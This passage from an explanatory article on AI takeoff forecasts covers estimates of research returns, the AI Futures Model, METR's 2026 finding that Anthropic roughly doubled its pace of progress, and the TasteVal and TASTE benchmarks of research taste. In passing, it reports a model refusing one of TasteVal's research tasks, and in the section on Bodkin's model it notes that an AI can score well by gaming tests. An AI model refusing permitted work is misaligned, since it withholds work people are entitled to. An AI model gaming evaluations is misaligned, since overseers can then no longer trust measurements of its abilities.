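### Rival estimates of r

Even without a ceiling, a takeoff accelerates only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, doubt that it is. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland's summary, Erdil and Barnett think r is probably near or below 1 once one accounts for experiment compute and data. If r starts above 1, they expect it to fall below 1 soon, ending the acceleration before software becomes ten times as efficient.

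Erdil and Barnett make the case mainly through the CES argument in their Epoch AI essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Their earlier research had found a software-only singularity about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, but they now think that assumption is probably wrong. Among the software fields they examined, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each at around three to four times a year, which suggests that the two are connected. They also cite an estimate of σ = 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which in Davidson's reconstruction limits AI research to about six times today's pace. Erdil and Barnett admit that the evidence is poor and that AI research could be an exception.

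Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that their estimates of r are higher and that r will probably stay well above 1. They mostly refer readers to Davidson on experiment compute. But their estimate of r, about 4, is based on guesses, so both sides are relying on judgement.

Davidson's estimates of r are also lower than Kokotajlo and Lifland's. His best guess was 2 in 2022 and had fallen to 1.2 by the time of the AI 2027 forecast. He mostly measures how much less compute new algorithms need to match an old system. Kokotajlo and Lifland want to know how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match a new system, which could be vastly more. They compare this to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years without becoming as good as the best chess programs. Davidson doubles r to allow for this effect, but they think that is not enough. The effect is hard to measure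 because doing so would require training old algorithms at enormous scale.

If AI does all the research and r stays constant, each doubling of ability takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 4% |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 35% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |

### The AI Futures Model

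In December 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced the forecast with a much more detailed model, which they describe in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It has a definite answer to the question of where taste belongs:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput.

The rebuilt model calculates throughput by combining coding labour and experiment compute in a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function, with a median ρ of about −0.15. Because ρ is negative, adding coding labour without adding compute can raise throughput only up to a ceiling. Research taste is a separate multiplier on throughput. The authors are very unsure how high the ceiling is, and their 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is 2 to 201 times.

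Research effort then improves software efficiency S at a rate of S^(1 − β) × research effort, where a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Better software raises effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, and AIs with more effective compute have better taste. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, each doubling of research speed comes sooner than the last as long as m is larger than β, even with no extra chips or coding. The authors call this a taste-only singularity.

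In the median case with Lifland's settings, doublings of research speed get slower if only taste improves. Taste gains 0.248 doublings for each doubling of effective compute, and β is 0.315, so each doubling of research speed takes 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2 times as long as the one before. The authors put the same ratio at about 0.7 in the AI 2027 forecast. In the terms of the earlier debate, the new median is an r of about 0.8. On taste alone, the authors' central estimate has therefore moved below 1, to Erdil and Barnett's side of that debate. The uncertainty is wide, though. Doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the old forecast.

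Most of this change comes from a new estimate of how quickly AI taste improves, which the old forecast didn't estimate separately. The authors looked at how quickly AIs had moved through the human range on various other measures and assumed that taste would behave similarly. Lifland told AXRP that this rate is the most important parameter for a fast takeoff and that essentially nobody had studied it publicly.

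The model also depends on taste continuing to grow in the same way far beyond the human range. In the model, a researcher about three standard deviations above the median has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, and every further three standard deviations multiplies taste by 3.7 again. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, commented that he had no idea whether an AI nine standard deviations above the median would find research ideas 50 times better. The old forecast's 80-fold improvement on the best human would require an AI about ten standard deviations above that human.

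The authors had previously treated labour as the only input to software progress before the superhuman coder (SC). Including experiment compute in the new forecast delayed the projected date for SC by about a year, out of a total delay of about five. The rest came from slower expected growth in compute and staff, less help from early AIs (including a correction for diminishing returns), and other revised estimates. After SC, however, the company's compute keeps growing in the new model, which speeds up the takeoff and makes a complete stall less likely. The model still gives a 38% chance that the step from SC to superintelligence is as fast as the old median of about a year.

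The new model's main starting point is the automated coder (AC), an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff but doesn't have to be as fast or as cheap as a superhuman coder. In the middle simulation with Lifland's settings, superintelligence follows about five years after the AC. Lifland and Kokotajlo both expect it sooner, with personal medians of two years and a year and a half respectively, according to Kwa.

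Lifland raised the chance of a takeoff in under three years from 43% to 60%, but the chance of one in under a year only from 26% to 30%, mainly because the model leaves out two things. The first is AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which could add a lot of compute within a few years. The second is the possibility that a company with abundant AI labour would switch to research that needs fewer experiments. The larger adjustment depends mostly on extra hardware, so it gives little support to the original claim that software alone could produce a takeoff within a year.

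Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment. He also questioned the model's link between late starts and slow takeoffs, because a company that automates research later will have far more compute. He trusts the model's takeoff forecast less than its forecast of when coding will be fully automated. He thinks disputes about how to build such models matter more at this stage than evidence about individual parameters.

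### Kwa's model without taste

Kwa then built a simpler model to see how much of the forecast holds without its most contested parts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters instead of 33. It applies Amdahl's law strictly, so once AI can do a share f of the tasks in AI research, labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it, and the model does not treat research taste separately. It combines labour and compute with a ρ of zero, the only simplification that Kwa expects to make the predicted dates earlier.

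The median simulation still passes 99% automation in 2032, and by 2035 research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. At 99% automation, labour is 100 times as productive, but because the model has steep diminishing returns, research speeds up only about 1.6 to 5 times under Kwa's parameter ranges. Growth in compute has a larger effect, and Kwa assumes that it continues at 2.6 times a year until 2029.

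These results are about how soon AI could automate research, and Kwa does not use them to forecast what happens afterwards. He notes that a takeoff could be faster than his model implies if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

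## What the measurements of 2026 show

Until the autumn of 2026, AI progress seemed somewhat slower than the AI 2027 story predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the story's numerical predictions with events and estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). By July, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75%.

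The results behind these averages were uneven. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. AI's contribution to software research was also lower than predicted, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. If progress continued at 65% of the story's pace, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, which moved the window to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

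Their forecasts nevertheless moved earlier during the year. In February, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The dates moved earlier in the first-quarter update and slightly again in August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland. By then they thought progress was at 70% to 90% of the story's pace. They also changed their model to allow for the time needed to train a new AI with better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

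### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evidence above comes mostly from public information. Over eleven weeks from mid-August to late October, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is large. The news summary *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

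The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one measure of general capability. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

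Including unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate, could explain the data from public models alone. That explanation is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

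Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions include the reasons for the 80% figure, so the number that matters most for the takeoff debate is a guess with little public support. The doubling of pace is better documented, but mostly for tasks with clear answers.

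### What the forecasters made of it

Five days after METR published its findings, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. That speedup was five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a SAR before 2029 at only 50%. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028.

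They reached the new dates in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate the recent growth of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much each ECI point adds to software speedup | July or December 2027 |
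| Keep only AI Futures Model simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These methods are not independent, because they draw on METR's assessment, Anthropic's own figures or both. The last method also keeps only the simulations that produced the observed speedup. These are few, because even with Kokotajlo's settings, the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup this large by November. If they produced it for the wrong reason, the dates they give for later events will be wrong too. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May made the forecast dates later, because the simulations then had to start from a slower rate of growth.

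Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error in the model's parameters and structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. The model had predicted too little acceleration, whereas their February grading had found AI's contribution to research behind schedule.

The 1.7 is not directly comparable with the takeoff forecast's multipliers of 5 and 25, which count only software progress. Overall progress also includes the gains from larger training runs. Suppose that half of normal progress comes from software and AI speeds up only that half, by a factor m. Then

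0.5 + 0.5m = 1.7, so m = 2.4.

The takeoff forecast's cruder method of doubling the overall speedup would give 3.4. Doubling always gives an answer that is too high by 1, because it treats the half of progress that comes from compute as if AI had sped it up too. An error of that size hardly matters for a multiplier of 10 but is significant for one of 2.4. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of overall progress would require software progress to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and the formula above gives 3. If software instead makes up two-thirds of progress, an overall speedup of 1.7 means a software speedup of about 2.1. With either share, Anthropic's multiplier was less than half the one that the takeoff forecast gives the superhuman coder.

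### How much of the speedup came from experiment compute?

A software speedup of 2.4 implies a larger speedup in researchers' work, since researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, uses a simple model in which labour and experiment compute matter equally. In this model, making software progress two to three times as fast with no extra experiment compute takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests that Anthropic might by now need about 10 times as much labour. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said that AI made them about 12 times as fast.

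Karthik Tadepalli had earlier endorsed METR's findings and shown that researchers working seven times as fast could account for most of the speedup. But *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI had that effect, Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute, or 98% of its researchers, than give up its best models, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

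The 91% comes from Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. With seven times the labour, a company could lose 91% of its compute and still progress about as fast as before, because 7^0.55 × 0.09^0.45 ≈ 1. OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off, and the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep using frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Under the same formula, the 30% figure implies a labour speedup of only about 1.3, which would make overall progress 10% to 12% faster.

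The survey probably gives a low estimate for Anthropic, because it covered a different company and its baseline was working with GPT-5.2 rather than without AI. Tadepalli also expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, though not by much. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from earlier in 2026, Greenblatt guessed that AI was speeding up researchers' work by a factor of about 1.55. A fourfold speedup of their work, which Greenblatt then considered very unlikely, would have raised overall progress by a factor of about 1.75.

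If labour doesn't explain the speedup, experiment compute might. Tadepalli suspects it does, and METR did not rule it out. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, because each chip is then used to test better ideas. According to Tadepalli, in Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI's help to researchers did not change.

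A follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% if Anthropic expanded its research compute in proportion to the uplift from AI. The exponents above roughly reproduce this result. If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

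Tadepalli has no figures for Anthropic's experiment compute and infers its growth from what a sensible company would do. AI could fairly be said to have indirectly caused Anthropic's extra spending on chips, but that would not support the 2025 takeoff forecast, which assumes no extra chips for experiments. If AI itself accounts for less than half of a doubling in pace, it multiplies overall progress by less than 1.5 and, by the earlier formula, software progress by less than 2.

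### Direct tests of research taste

The takeoff forecast relies on AI getting more from each experiment, and until late 2026 there was little direct evidence on whether AI could do this better than people. Most earlier tests of research judgement had models rank finished papers or compared the models' ideas with papers that later had a large impact. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) instead had models choose experiments and measured how well those experiments turned out.

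TasteVal has eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI under test plays the researcher. It describes an experiment, a separate coding agent implements and runs it, and the researcher reads the results before proposing the next experiment. The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so better programming cannot give one model an advantage. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip and 120 hours in total.

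Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, gave them the same budgets and the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They measured taste as compute efficiency, so a model that reaches the expert's score with half the computing time has twice the taste. This closely matches the takeoff forecast's definition.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best model, with 2.3 times the efficiency of the expert standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one of the eight tasks, but comparing all the models and experts on the other seven gives almost the same result. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly in salary. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

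If that trend continued, models would be 80 times as efficient as TasteVal's experts in about 15 months. The takeoff forecast requires an ASI to have the same 80-fold advantage over the best human researcher, whereas TasteVal compares models with only the best of a few experts on each task. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much compute they used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. The two measures can differ because each further improvement in score usually takes more computing time than the last, so a slightly better result can take many more hours to reach. AI could therefore match experts' results with much less compute without greatly surpassing them.

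The models also had weaknesses that the headline number doesn't reflect. The best human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human submissions had none either, so this finding reflects what the tasks reward more than a gap between people and AI. These results don't show whether the trend would continue in research that needs new ideas.

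Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. The best model was reportedly 60% accurate, compared with 77% for human experts. This is compatible with the TasteVal result because the tests measure different skills. In TasteVal, the researcher is given the problem, gets a score after each successful experiment, and can correct mistakes. In TASTE, a model has to judge a proposal without that feedback.

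TasteVal and TASTE also use different standards. TasteVal compares choices with actual outcomes, while TASTE, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out, compares them with experts' preferences. A model would therefore lose marks on TASTE for being right where the experts were wrong.

In a further experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from the models on four tasks, so the models had to build their own measures of progress. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, which suggests that the feedback matters, though with only four tasks the fall was not statistically significant. The experts could see their scores, so 0.54 is a lower bound on how the model would compare with experts under equal conditions. An older model's efficiency fell by a similar proportion, so there was no sign that taste improves more slowly when the score is hidden.

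### The part of taste that is hard to check

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their measurement into the AI Futures Model, with Kokotajlo's settings from August. On TasteVal, taste doubled with every 4.6 points on the ECI, where the model had assumed about 8. The faster rate raised the model's probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

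They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the trend continues, that it carries over from experiments on one chip to a leading company's huge experiments, and that the skills TasteVal doesn't test, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve just as fast.

In *AI Takeoff*, Ron Bodkin (2026) built a model that drops the last of these assumptions. Bodkin separates two kinds of judgement: whether a gain in a small experiment will survive at full scale, and whether a better test score means the AI has become more useful. AI can learn the first from feedback, because a company can check it by running the larger experiment. The second is harder to learn, because the evidence comes slowly from real use and an AI can score well by gaming the tests.

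In Bodkin's main case, the judgement about scale improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, as taste does in the AI Futures Model, while the judgement about usefulness improves by only half a standard deviation. In the AI Futures Model's units, the judgement about scale grows by a factor of 3.7 a year and the judgement about usefulness by a factor of about 1.24. TED-AI then arrives in February 2029. If both improve at the faster rate, it arrives in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027.

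The half standard deviation is an assumption, and TasteVal's hidden-score experiment does not support it. But that experiment hid only the scoring method, and its tasks still had a definite score. Bodkin is concerned with research in which no test fully captures the goal, and nobody has yet measured how quickly AI improves at that kind of research.

Tadepalli raises a related doubt about what happens after AI research is automated. The AI Futures Model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as more AI research, so faster research brings TED-AI closer. People who expect a slower path often argue that AI will first need data from other fields, which researchers can't collect just by running more experiments on their own chips. METR studied progress at Anthropic, not this later step, so its findings support an earlier SAR more strongly than they support a short wait between SAR and superintelligence.
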